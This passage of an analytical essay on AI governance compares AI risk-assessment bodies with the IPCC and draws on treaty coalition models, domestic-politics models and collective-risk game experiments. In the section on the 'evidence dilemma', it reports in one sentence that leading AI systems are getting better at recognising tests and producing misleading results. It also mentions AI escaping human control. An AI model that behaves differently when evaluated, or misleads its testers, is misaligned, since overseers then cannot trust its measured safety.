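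Critics can use the edits to show that the final text is milder than the draft, but to show that it is too mild, they would have to compare its predictions with what later happened. The edits that Hai and Hughes describe mostly changed what the summaries say about remedies and blame. Readers therefore have reason to suspect that a negotiated summary is vague about what governments should do, but less reason to assume that it understates the danger.

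### How the two AI bodies differ

Neither of the main AI assessment bodies uses line-by-line approval. The British government alone set the original procedures for the International AI Safety Report, and it gave the chair, Bengio, full control over the text. The government representatives who advised the experts could comment on drafts and record their dissent. According to Pouget and colleagues, Ireland's representative added a short note of dissent in 2024, objecting that the interim report's general tone was "excessively negative". At an IPCC session, such an objection could have held up the summary for hours.

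Governments that dislike the result can still withhold their support. Thirty countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, including the United Kingdom, China and the EU. The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, did not, and the report was published without its endorsement. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether the US government objected to the content or declined as part of its wider withdrawal from international projects at the time.

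Governments created the UN panel through a General Assembly resolution. The Secretary-General recommends experts after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. But the resolution does not provide for governments to approve the panel's report. The experts write the text, and the panel's co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. In this respect the panel is closer to Bengio's group than to the IPCC.

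Governments still have some indirect influence over the panel. They set its remit and can replace its members when their terms end. The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's mandate in the session that begins in September 2027. The experts therefore know that governments will decide their future soon after their first few reports.

The Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026 only because the United States asked it to. The United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* adds that Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, which means 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. Russia and China voted in favour, according to the Inquirer.

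Ukraine said it supported the panel but abstained over Russia's nominee, an expert who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The United States objected to the panel itself. The panel published its first findings more than four months after the vote, so the United States cannot have been reacting to them.

### Is a negotiated text harder to disown?

Supporters of the IPCC model accept that negotiation can soften a text, but argue that it also makes the text harder for governments to reject. Some evidence supports this. Hai points out that the 2021 Glasgow Climate Pact paraphrases several statements from an IPCC summary. Even the United Arab Emirates appealed to the IPCC's authority when it resisted a phase-out of fossil fuels.

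Approving a finding does not commit a government to any policy. American delegates helped approve the IPCC's 2023 summary, but the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, which it could do without disputing any of the science.

Governments can disown an independent report more easily than one they have approved, as the United States showed when it refused to back the 2026 AI report. But if that report had needed American approval, the United States could have demanded weaker wording in return for signing, or blocked the text altogether. No AI assessment has gone through line-by-line approval, so there is no direct evidence of how much the process would weaken a text or how much more governments would respect the result.

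### Why good science is not enough

*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, by Clark, Mitchell and Cash, describes a research programme that tried to explain why some assessments influence decisions and others don't. The researchers at first looked mainly at the reports' content and how much people trusted the science. After a first round of case studies, they concluded that the process of producing a report, in which scientists and officials argue and learn from one another, usually matters more than the report itself.

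Clark and colleagues also concluded that the intended users of an assessment must see it as salient (relevant to the decisions they face), credible (based on science they trust) and legitimate (produced by a fair process that took account of their concerns). All three qualities seemed necessary for an assessment to have influence, but even together they did not guarantee it. They developed these ideas from cases and left it to others to test them rigorously.

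Audiences can judge the same assessment differently, and the speeches at the February vote suggest that governments wanted different things from the UN panel. China asked it to make help with building AI capacity a "core issue", which is mainly about salience. The United Kingdom wanted it to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements, which would help its credibility. The United States questioned the UN's right to do this work at all, an objection about legitimacy that better evidence about AI risks would not resolve.

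Clark and colleagues add that steps to improve one quality often damage another. Involving more governments may make a report more legitimate, for example, but also slower and more open to political pressure. Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment a year before the UN created its panel, concluded that no single body could meet all the demands on an AI assessment. They proposed two:

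- The UN would run a broad assessment of AI's risks and benefits, which scientists and governments would write together over several years, much as the IPCC does.
- Independent scientists would write a narrower report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced systems. Governments might endorse its questions but would not control its answers.

The second report would need a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues found no ideal candidate. The national AI safety institutes had expertise but came from a small group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD had experience but only 38 members, and it generally worked by consensus. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, was more independent and inclusive but depended on project funding. The UN could formally request the independent report as a source for its own, but Pouget and colleagues warned against tying the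 two so closely that a dispute in one would delay the other.

There are now two bodies, but the UN panel is not the one Pouget and colleagues recommended. It reports every year, and governments do not write the text with the experts. It looks more like the UN's scientific committee on radiation, whose reports governments review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well, partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. They feared that a scientist-led UN panel would dilute the discussion of AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The panel's wide remit makes dilution plausible. More government involvement might have won over some states, but probably not the United States, which objected to the UN taking on the subject at all.

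## Why would a state refuse a strong measure after a severe warning?

A government may refuse a strong measure because it doubts the warning, because it takes the warning seriously but wants better evidence before acting, or because it fully believes the warning but hopes other countries will deal with the danger. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, since a government with any of them may say that the science is not yet settled.

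### The case for waiting

In March 2001 George W. Bush told four senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, partly because of "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". Six months later the European Commission's delegation in Washington accepted that uncertainties remained but argued that delay could make climate change faster and more expensive. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, cites both statements as an example of governments drawing opposite conclusions from uncertainty.

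Waiting makes most sense when a measure is expensive and better evidence is expected. Take again the disaster that would cost $1,000 billion and the treaty that would prevent it for $20 billion, and suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the danger is real. Signing now costs $20 billion whether or not it is. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger is not real. If it is real, the government pays $20 billion to sign later, provided the evidence arrives in time, and loses $1,000 billion if the evidence arrives too late. On average, waiting is cheaper as long as the chance of the evidence arriving too late is below about 18 percent. Two governments can therefore agree on how bad and how likely a disaster is and still disagree about waiting, if they differ on whether the evidence will arrive in time.

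The UN's AI panel says that clear evidence may come too late, a problem its report calls an "evidence dilemma". The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. States usually need years to negotiate a treaty. More testing may not provide clear evidence either, because leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results.

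Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

This is a good reason to doubt that the evidence will come in time, but it doesn't settle the argument. The panel's summary says only that the evidence might come too late. It doesn't estimate the probability, which the calculation depends on. The lack of a guarantee is also not evidence of danger, since science can guarantee the safety of few technologies.

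Irreversible harm is the usual argument for acting early, but money spent on prevention may be impossible to recover. Kolstad notes that this is a reason to delay pollution controls, even though lasting environmental damage is a reason to cut pollution sooner. A government could similarly regret building an expensive licensing system for AI if the dangers prove minor. But it could close that system down, whereas a loss of control over AI might be permanent.

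A state may also accept that the danger is real but doubt the remedy. According to Kolstad, the economist Richard Cooper studied the history of international public health agreements and concluded that countries are unlikely to cooperate while they disagree about what their actions would achieve. This seems a reasonable worry about AI too. If experts know of no safeguard that works reliably, a government may ask what a treaty would require it to do.

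Better evidence can make agreement harder. Oran Young has suggested that states find it easier to agree while they don't know how much each will gain or lose. Kolstad describes a model by Na and Shin in which three countries all cooperate if they negotiate before learning their own costs and benefits. Once they know these, at least one may do better by leaving.

Some governments that ask for more evidence are probably waiting for other countries to act first. *A well-timed shift from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* points out that a country may delay in the hope that others will develop the necessary technology, or that its rivals will take on the expense first and lose their competitive advantage. Better evidence would not persuade such a country, because it already believes that someone should act.

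### How free riding shrinks a treaty

A state free rides when it benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. Economists have studied free riding with models of self-enforcing treaties, which have to hold together without an outside authority. An early example is Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Barrett and others borrowed their idea of a stable treaty from research on business cartels, whose members also want everyone else to hold back.

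A simple version, close to the one Kolstad uses, has N identical states, each of which either acts or does nothing. Acting costs a state c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of b. If b is smaller than c, no state will act alone. When k states act, each of them gains kb − c and every other state gains kb, compared with nobody acting. States first choose whether to join a treaty. The members then decide jointly whether to act, while each outsider decides for itself.

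A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In this model, the only stable size is the smallest number of members, k, for which kb is greater than c.

Suppose there are 20 states, each gives up c = 10 if it acts, and each receives b = 2.2 for every state that acts. If four states acted, each would receive 8.8 and give up 10, so they would not act. If five acted, each would receive 11 and give up 10, a gain of 1. If one of the five left, the other four would stop acting and the leaver would lose that gain, so it stays. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies similar models to infectious disease, describes this kind of reaction as an implicit carrot and stick.

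The 15 outsiders each receive 11 without acting. An outsider that joined would raise every state's benefit to 13.2 but would have to give up 10, leaving it with 3.2 instead of 11. The treaty therefore stops at five members. The 20 states together gain 170, but would gain 680 if all of them acted.

If a new assessment finds the danger twice as bad, b rises to 4.4. Three states are then enough to make acting worthwhile, so any further member can leave knowing the rest will carry on. The total gain is 234 out of a possible 1,560. The table adds a very mild danger and two graver ones.

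| Benefit of one state's action to each state (b) | States that act | Total gain | Possible gain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 2.2 | 5 | 170 | 680 | 25% |
| 4.4 | 3 | 234 | 1,560 | 15% |
| 9 | 2 | 340 | 3,400 | 10% |
| 11 | 20, each unaided | 4,200 | 4,200 | 100% |

A worse warning can thus shrink the group that acts and widen the gap between what states achieve and what would be best for them all. The gap closes only when the danger is so great that b exceeds c and each state acts in its own interest. The treaty makes no difference in that case, because the states would have done the same without it. At the other end of the table, every state joins, but there is almost nothing to gain. Kolstad calls this pattern "a well-known, though depressing, result".

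In the model, a worse warning means a larger b. But b also depends on how likely the disaster is and how much one state's action would reduce that risk, so an assessment that AI is more dangerous and safeguards are less effective than previously thought might leave b unchanged.

### What changes when the assumptions change

The assumption that all states are identical is false for AI. The United Nations panel reports that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. If most other states restrained their AI industries, the danger from frontier models would hardly change.

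Suppose that only two of the 20 states can do anything useful, with c still at 10. If b is 6, cooperation is easier, because each of the two would gain 12 and lose 10, and neither could leave without ending the arrangement. If b is 4, each would gain only 8, so neither would act, although action by both would bring the 20 states a net gain of 140. Cooperation is then harder, because most of the benefit would go to the other 18 states, which would have to find some way to compensate the two. The example leaves out the fear that restraint will give a rival the lead, which is a serious obstacle between Washington and Beijing.

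Economists disagree about how much differences between states generally help cooperation. According to Kolstad, later work by Barrett found that these differences can reduce free riding and support larger treaties. But *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reports that Pavlova and de Zeeuw found that large treaties form only if they include countries that contribute little.

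The model also gives states an all-or-nothing choice. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis proved in 2006 that if states can choose how much to do, and benefits and costs follow the quadratic curves that economists often assume, a treaty will have at most four members however many countries there are. So the small size of treaties doesn't depend on the all-or-nothing choice, though the relation between greater danger and fewer members may depend on it.

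A more important assumption in the basic model is that a state expects the other members to stay in the treaty if it leaves, and to do the best they can without it. *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) describes an alternative in which states are farsighted and expect one departure to set off others. In the example with b = 2.2, a treaty of all 20 states can then last. Each member gains 34, but if one leaves, others follow until the treaty settles at 15 members, and the first to leave ends up with 33. *Self-enforcing climate coalitions for farsighted countries* (Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg, 2022) likewise finds that a treaty of all countries may form, even when the countries differ.

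Hoel and de Zeeuw caution that this may fail if it takes time to notice that a state has stopped cooperating. The delay could be long for AI, since a government may be able to hide what its companies or agencies are training. The economists Chander and Tulkens assume that the whole treaty collapses as soon as any country leaves, which is enough to keep every country in. Kolstad doubts that states would believe such a threat, because the remaining members would normally do better by continuing to cooperate.

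Uncertainty about the danger also affects the size of a treaty. Kolstad compares three situations. To illustrate them, suppose that b in the example is now equally likely to be 1.1 or 5.5.

- If states know which it is, the treaty has ten members in the mild case and two in the severe case, or six on average.
- If they never find out, they go by the average b of 3.3, and four join.
- If they must join now but will learn the truth before deciding whether to act, only two join. In a larger treaty, each member would be tempted to leave, because the others would still act if the danger proved severe.

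The prospect of better evidence can discourage states from joining, although Kolstad finds that it can encourage them to join if the severe case is unlikely enough. *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty* (Boucher and Bramoullé, 2010) finds that when risk-averse countries try to reduce a shared harm, uncertainty tends to lower the number of signatories but make each of them do more.

Finally, in the basic model, states bargain over only one problem, and costs are fixed. Osmani and Tol point out that such models cannot explain treaties with high membership, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. *Earth stewardship* attributes the protocol's success partly to its threat to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Such a threat can create a coordination problem, in which each state wants to join if enough others do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade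 Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, regard creating a coordination problem as the best that a link to trade can achieve. That would still be an improvement, because in Barrett's view the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination.

The cost of a strong measure can also change. Hoel and de Zeeuw show that a large treaty can form if joint research could make a clean technology cheap enough for each country to adopt on its own. Otherwise, the treaty achieves very little. Research that made AI safeguards cheaper might help in the same way.

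### Who is in danger and who pays

Free riding explains why states that face the same danger may leave others to pay for preventing it. But states often differ in how much danger they face and how much prevention would cost them. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta used these two differences in *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994) to predict a country's position in environmental negotiations.

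| | Low cost of action | High cost of action |
|---|---|---|
| **High vulnerability** | Pusher: calls for a strong treaty | Intermediate: has reasons on both sides |
| **Low vulnerability** | Bystander: has little at stake | Dragger: resists |

They compared these predictions with what countries did in negotiations on the ozone layer and on acid rain in Europe, and found that the predictions fitted fairly well.

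In this scheme, a severe warning makes a state feel more vulnerable but does not lower its costs. It can turn bystanders into pushers, so many more governments call for action, while the states that would have to pay move only from resistance to ambivalence. If the assessment also implies that stricter controls are necessary, it raises those states' costs as well.

The response to the AI warnings of 2026 partly fits this scheme. Finland and Norway, which led the call for control of frontier models, would give up little by restricting them, because American and Chinese companies make nearly all the leading ones. Barbados has a similar interest in making foreign laboratories pay for the damage their agents do. The United States has far more to lose from restrictions. But it is not obviously less vulnerable to an AI catastrophe, so it is an intermediate rather than a dragger, and the scheme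 is least informative about intermediates.

Strict controls could also hurt countries without AI companies by delaying their access to AI for medicine or education. Developing countries have repeatedly asked for help with AI capacity, which suggests that their governments care a great deal about this access. Such a government may fear AI and still oppose a measure that would make it scarcer or more expensive.

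### Leaders and their voters

A leader who wants a strong agreement also has to get it accepted at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) as a two-level game, in which governments bargain with each other while each also needs the consent of its parliament, its voters or its main interest groups. Putnam called the set of agreements that could win this consent the country's win-set. An agreement is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap.

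The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which makes the American win-set for binding treaties small. Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, the US government insisted that national emission targets be non-binding pledges. *Domestic Politics, Climate Change, and International Ambition* (2015), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, defended this position on the grounds that the Senate was unlikely to ratify anything stronger. A modest text may therefore be the strongest that a well-meaning government can deliver. But Putnam also noted that a small win-set can help a negotiator, who can refuse a concession by pointing to the legislature at home. If agreement requires consensus, the country with the smallest win-set can weaken the terms for everyone.

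Interest groups can make a win-set smaller than the public's preferences alone would. In climate policy, the costs of action fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, which gives them strong reasons to resist it. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* discusses this problem as political capture. AI development is also concentrated in a few companies, which would bear much of the cost of a limit on frontier models, while the benefit of greater safety would be spread thinly over everyone else.

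*Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision* (Melnick, 2025) presents a model in which publicity fails to overcome this resistance. Many hope it will work because, if every government has to publish a pledge, voters can see which leaders are serious and reward them.

Voters in the model want some action on a global problem but bear part of the cost. Some leaders, whom Melnick calls honest, share the typical voter's preferences. Others, whom he calls captured, also serve an interest group that would lose from action. Voters cannot tell which type their leader is. The leader sends an international organisation an ambitious or a modest pledge, and the organisation publishes a somewhat imprecise report of it. The leader then chooses how much to do. Voters see the report and an imperfect sign of the leader's effort, then decide whether to keep the leader in office.

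Captured leaders want to look honest, so they copy whatever honest leaders pledge. Honest leaders want to look different from captured ones, so they avoid pledges that captured leaders are copying, even if this means promising less than they are willing to do. The only stable outcome is for both kinds to choose at random and make ambitious pledges equally often. Voters then learn nothing from a pledge, however precise the report is, and leaders do exactly as much as they would if the organisation did not exist.

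Elections still raise effort in this model. Using the values from one of Melnick's graphs, leaders who did not care about re-election would choose an effort of 2 if honest and 1 if captured. Solving his equations with the election included gives about 2.6 and 1.3, because both kinds of leader do more than they would like in order to appear honest. This pressure depends on voters seeing their leaders' actual policies, so Melnick suggests that international organisations might do more good by helping voters see what their governments have done.

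He adds that the voter can stand for anyone whose support a leader needs, including a member of the elite in a country without free elections. If his argument carries over to AI, a government's signature on a voluntary text such as the Finnish-Norwegian call is weak evidence of how it will treat its own companies. A cautious pledge is weak evidence too, since an honest leader may have made it.

Melnick's result is theoretical, and it depends on pledges having no downside for the states that make them. Melnick and Smith (2025), in *Shaming Paris*, study a case in which they can have one. Two parties, Green and Brown, set emission targets with elections in mind. Foreign criticism of a country that misses its target can affect what its leaders do, and therefore what they promise. In this setting, leaders choose an ambitious target only if it helps them win elections.

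Some evidence also suggests that publicity has more force than Melnick's model allows. UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act on climate* describes a survey about the Paris Agreement's system for comparing countries' efforts, in which 57 percent of respondents expected naming and shaming to affect their own country's climate policy substantially. The survey measured expectations rather than effects, and the respondents with the most faith in shaming tended to come from democracies with strong institutions and ambitious climate commitments, where governments probably need the least pressure.

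## Do people and negotiators cooperate more when the warning is worse?

The coalition model predicts that a graver danger can leave fewer states willing to act. Researchers cannot give the same governments two different warnings and compare the results, but they can run a similar test with students. In the usual laboratory game, players pay into a shared account to prevent a disaster, and the experimenter decides how likely the disaster is, how much it costs and how much the players know about it. Groups do better when the disaster is more likely, but their success also depends heavily on whether they know how much money is needed to prevent it.

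### Making the disaster more likely

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game that several later experiments build on. Six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept the money they had left. If it held less, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

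A player who pays an equal share of the target keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 at the 90 percent risk, €20 at the 50 percent risk and €36 at the 10 percent risk. Preventing the disaster is therefore clearly worth the money only at the highest risk. Groups generally missed the target at the two lower risks. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which later reused the 90 percent version, reports that only about half of the original groups reached the target even at that risk.

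The players who faced a 10 percent risk were right to gamble. The failures at 90 percent are more striking, because success would have left the average player five times better off than if nobody had paid. But a payment is wasted if the group misses its target, so a player who expects the others to hold back has good reason to hold back too. The players also could not tell one another their plans.

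Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, gave some players that opportunity. They ran the game with 240 students, again in groups of six, and set the risk at 50 percent. A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, each player paid €2 a round. In the unequal groups, three "poor" players paid €4 a round and three "rich" players paid nothing. Half the groups could announce non-binding pledges after the third and seventh rounds.

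| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal players** | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| **Rich and poor players** | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich players offset their head start by paying more early on. They paid an average of €3.17 in the fourth round, while rich players in the groups that failed paid €2.06. The poor players would not compensate for rich players who held back. Afterwards, 90 percent of the poor players agreed that the rich should have paid more, but only 62 percent of the rich players did.

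Tavoni and colleagues say that communication increased success "dramatically", which is a little strong for ten groups per version. Even the largest improvement, from two successes to six, narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication helped, because it kept cooperative players cooperating after their group had fallen behind, although free riders ignored it.

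### Knowing where the danger begins

The players in these games always knew that €120 would be enough, but some players in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) did not know how much they needed. The 400 students in the experiment played in groups of ten, and each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, which represents the benefit of slowing gradual climate change. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every member lost a further sum. Players first proposed a group total and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding, and then chose once how many chips to buy.

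| What players knew | Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups that avoided the loss | Average total proposed | Average total bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both threshold and loss | 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 |
| Threshold only | 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 |
| Loss only | 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 |
| Neither | 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 |

Players who didn't know how bad the damage would be cooperated just as well as those who did. When players didn't know the threshold, they proposed more but bought about half as many chips. Most of them bought fewer than they had pledged, while almost all players who knew the threshold bought at least as many as they had pledged. In a questionnaire, players indicated that they had used their proposals to encourage the others to pay. An uncertain threshold thus produced a gap much like the one between AI declarations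 and AI measures, although every player faced the same danger and understood the rules.

The payoffs explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and every player plans to buy 15, ten cheap and five expensive, for €6. A player who buys none saves €6 and gives up €0.75 in shared benefits, a gain of €5.25. But the group then misses the threshold, and the player loses €15. Because the group needs every player's contribution, the threat of disaster deters free riding. Uncertainty about the damage didn't matter because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than a player could gain by cheating.

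If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group's total is already in that range, one more expensive chip raises the chance of safety by about one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 in shared benefits. The buyer therefore spends €1 and gets back €0.20, while the group gets back €2 because all ten players benefit equally. Each player would like the others to buy more chips but again does better by free riding.

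The width of the range is what matters in this calculation. If the threshold lies somewhere within a range of only ten chips, one more chip raises the chance of safety by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer, and the chip is a good purchase. The range at which players should stop cooperating is

dividing line = loss ÷ (cost of an expensive chip − its shared benefit to the buyer) = 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

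In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with the same rules and five widths for the range of uncertainty about the tipping point.

| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
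| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30 percent chance of safety. In the 140–160 version every group suffered the loss, so a small increase in uncertainty ruined cooperation. The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment so exactly that they probably come from the same groups, and so would not be a replication.

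The formula also shows how a more severe warning could help. If the loss were €30 instead of €15, players should be able to cooperate over a range of up to about 32 chips. For the widest range, the loss would have to be at least €95, roughly three times a player's starting money. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the average loss at €15, so they did not test this. But the formula suggests that a more severe assessment encourages cooperation mainly when experts already know roughly where the danger lies. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, adds that a known threshold makes agreement easy only if the benefits of avoiding it are high compared with the costs.

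### Whether an early warning can restore cooperation

In real life, scientists may learn more about a threshold as it gets closer. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether this would help. They had 240 people at an Australian university play Milinski's ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 each. A group that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of its remaining money.

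Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of these groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132.

Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90 percent paid in at least $120. Among the groups that didn't know it, the share was 30 percent with no further information, 40 percent after the vaguer warning and 70 percent after the more precise one. The difference between 90 and 30 percent confirms that uncertainty about the threshold does harm. But with so few groups, even the rise from 30 to 70 percent could be due to chance. Only 20 percent of the groups that received the more precise warning paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

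Cooperation collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's game but not in this one. Groups that faced the full range of uncertainty paid an average of $101, compared with $119 in the groups that knew the threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that the best total for a group facing that uncertainty was about $107, because guarding against every possible threshold would have used up all its money. Much of the fall in payments may therefore have been sensible. Groups that received the vaguer warning fell much further short of their best total, paying only $109 when the best was $156.

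Hurlstone and colleagues also note earlier evidence that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none. A warning about a possible catastrophe may therefore increase contributions even if nobody can say where the danger begins, though not by enough to prevent the catastrophe.

The AI assessments are in this position because their experts disagree about how close AI systems are to escaping human control. In terms of the game, the possible loss is enormous and the range is very wide. These experiments suggest that further research would have to locate the danger quite precisely before governments had much more reason to cooperate. Showing which capability makes a risk serious may do more for cooperation than finding that the risk is even more severe.

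Governments can instead set a legal threshold, as the EU did with the computing limit in its AI Act. A legal threshold is easier to see than a natural one, but crossing it doesn't trigger a disaster. Fear of disaster therefore won't make anyone respect it, and governments have to add penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg come to a similar conclusion about the climate and recommend measures such as trade restrictions.

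### When a warning discourages people

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that stresses a danger to change people's behaviour. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes a loosely related experiment, in which Milinski and others asked groups of six students to pay for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. Half of the groups first read a report by experts on the state of climate research, and these groups paid more. Payments also rose substantially when students could see what the others had paid.

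Expert information is at most a mild fear appeal, so this experiment doesn't show what a frightening message would do. A more alarming message can backfire if it persuades people that they have already failed. Tavoni and colleagues point out that once a group can no longer reach its target, a player does best to stop paying and hope to be lucky. The vaguer early warning in Hurlstone's experiment neither discouraged players in this way nor significantly increased their payments.

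These results are compatible if people respond to a warning only when they think their own effort can still make a difference. If so, an assessment that describes catastrophic AI risks and reports that no safeguard works reliably could worry governments more without making them more willing to act.

### How real negotiators respond to forecasts

Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference (*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, 2017). More than half were negotiators, and eight led their country's delegation. The policymakers first estimated how likely the world was to warm by less than 2 °C, 2–3 °C, 3–4 °C or more than 4 °C by 2100. They then saw climate model forecasts for an emissions path based on countries' pledges, and gave new estimates for that path.

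Bosetti and colleagues argue that the rational answer was to repeat the models' forecast, since few of the policymakers could forecast better than the models. Only 19 percent of the policymakers came close to repeating it. Another 61 percent moved towards the forecast, but on average the new estimates stayed closer to people's earlier beliefs than to the forecast. Eighteen percent did not change any of their four estimates. A comparison group of 140 business students started from similar beliefs and moved further towards the forecast.

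Part of this resistance may come from misunderstanding the question, which told people to assume a particular path of emissions. Experts may have doubted that countries would follow that path and adjusted their answers. The policymakers were also more confident than the students in their first estimates. But negotiators and the other policymakers at the conference were about equally confident, so confidence cannot explain why negotiators stayed further from the forecast. Bosetti and colleagues suggest that negotiators may have been reluctant to depart from their government's position.

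Policymakers also moved their estimates closer to the forecast when they saw each model's estimate as well as the overall range, but this had no effect on the students. People who write AI assessments may therefore learn little about how diplomats will read a chart or summary by testing it on students. They also shouldn't assume that officials handle probabilities easily. Only 18 percent of respondents gave first estimates that added up to 100 percent, so the researchers had to rescale the rest.

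Most of the policymakers were already pessimistic before they saw the forecasts. Their median estimate of the chance of staying below 2 °C was 8 percent, even though they were surveyed at the conference where governments agreed to keep warming "well below" that level. If these answers were honest, ignorance of the danger was probably not the main reason for weak commitments, and the negotiators would have learned little from a more alarming forecast.

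*Climate negotiators' and scientists' assessments of the climate negotiations* (Dannenberg, Zitzelsberger and Tavoni, 2017) found similar pessimism in a survey of 656 people from more than 130 countries, conducted in the months before the Paris conference. Respondents had little confidence that national pledges would meet the 2 °C target, but they were more positive when asked general questions, such as how useful the climate conferences were.

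People who had attended more conferences in a national delegation tended to answer the general questions more favourably. Each additional conference in the relevant years raised the chance of a favourable view of the Kyoto Protocol by about 9 percentage points. But experienced delegates were slightly more pessimistic than others about whether the pledges would meet the 2 °C target. Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that delegates may hold favourable general views because they want to think well of their own work, or because they know about progress that outsiders don't see.

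Disappointed delegates also seem to stop attending. Among delegates with similar experience, those who attended the two latest conferences were about 21 percentage points more likely than those who did not to expect countries to keep their pledges. If AI diplomacy follows the same pattern, the officials who stay in it longest may be too ready to see a modest declaration as a success, though they may also be better judges of what is achievable.

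The survey's response rate was only 6.6 percent overall and 5 percent among the conference delegates. Respondents came from much the same regions as nonrespondents, but they may have had different opinions. Neither this survey nor the Paris interviews measured whether a worse forecast makes a negotiator more willing to accept a costly agreement.

### How far the games apply to states

The players in most of these games were students who risked at most about €40, which the experimenters had given them. Bosetti and colleagues' results are direct evidence that students and policymakers can react differently to the same information. A delegate also follows instructions and cannot decide alone to pay more after reading an alarming report. Players pay to prevent a loss they would suffer themselves, whereas a government may impose costs on its voters or companies today to prevent harm that others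 would suffer decades later.

Some of these differences suggest that states will do worse than students. Tavoni and colleagues warn that real climate damage is partly gradual and falls unequally on countries, both of which make cooperation harder. But states, unlike the players, can negotiate for years and punish countries that break their word. The games are more useful for showing which conditions help or harm cooperation than for predicting how often states will succeed.

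The games fit AI less well than they fit the climate. Emission cuts in different countries add up, as payments do in the game. But one careless developer might lose control of a dangerous system even if all the others were cautious, so a large total effort might not be enough. The games also give nobody a reason to want to be ahead, since anyone who pays too little saves money but gains no power over the others.

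*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds this rivalry. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind, and less often when they were ahead. These circumstances explained their behaviour better than their general willingness to take risks. The patterns come from exploratory analyses, so other experiments need to confirm them. If they hold for governments, a state that believes a grave warning about AI may still take more risks when it thinks a rival is pulling ahead.

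## Why have the United States and China agreed to talk but not to limit AI development?

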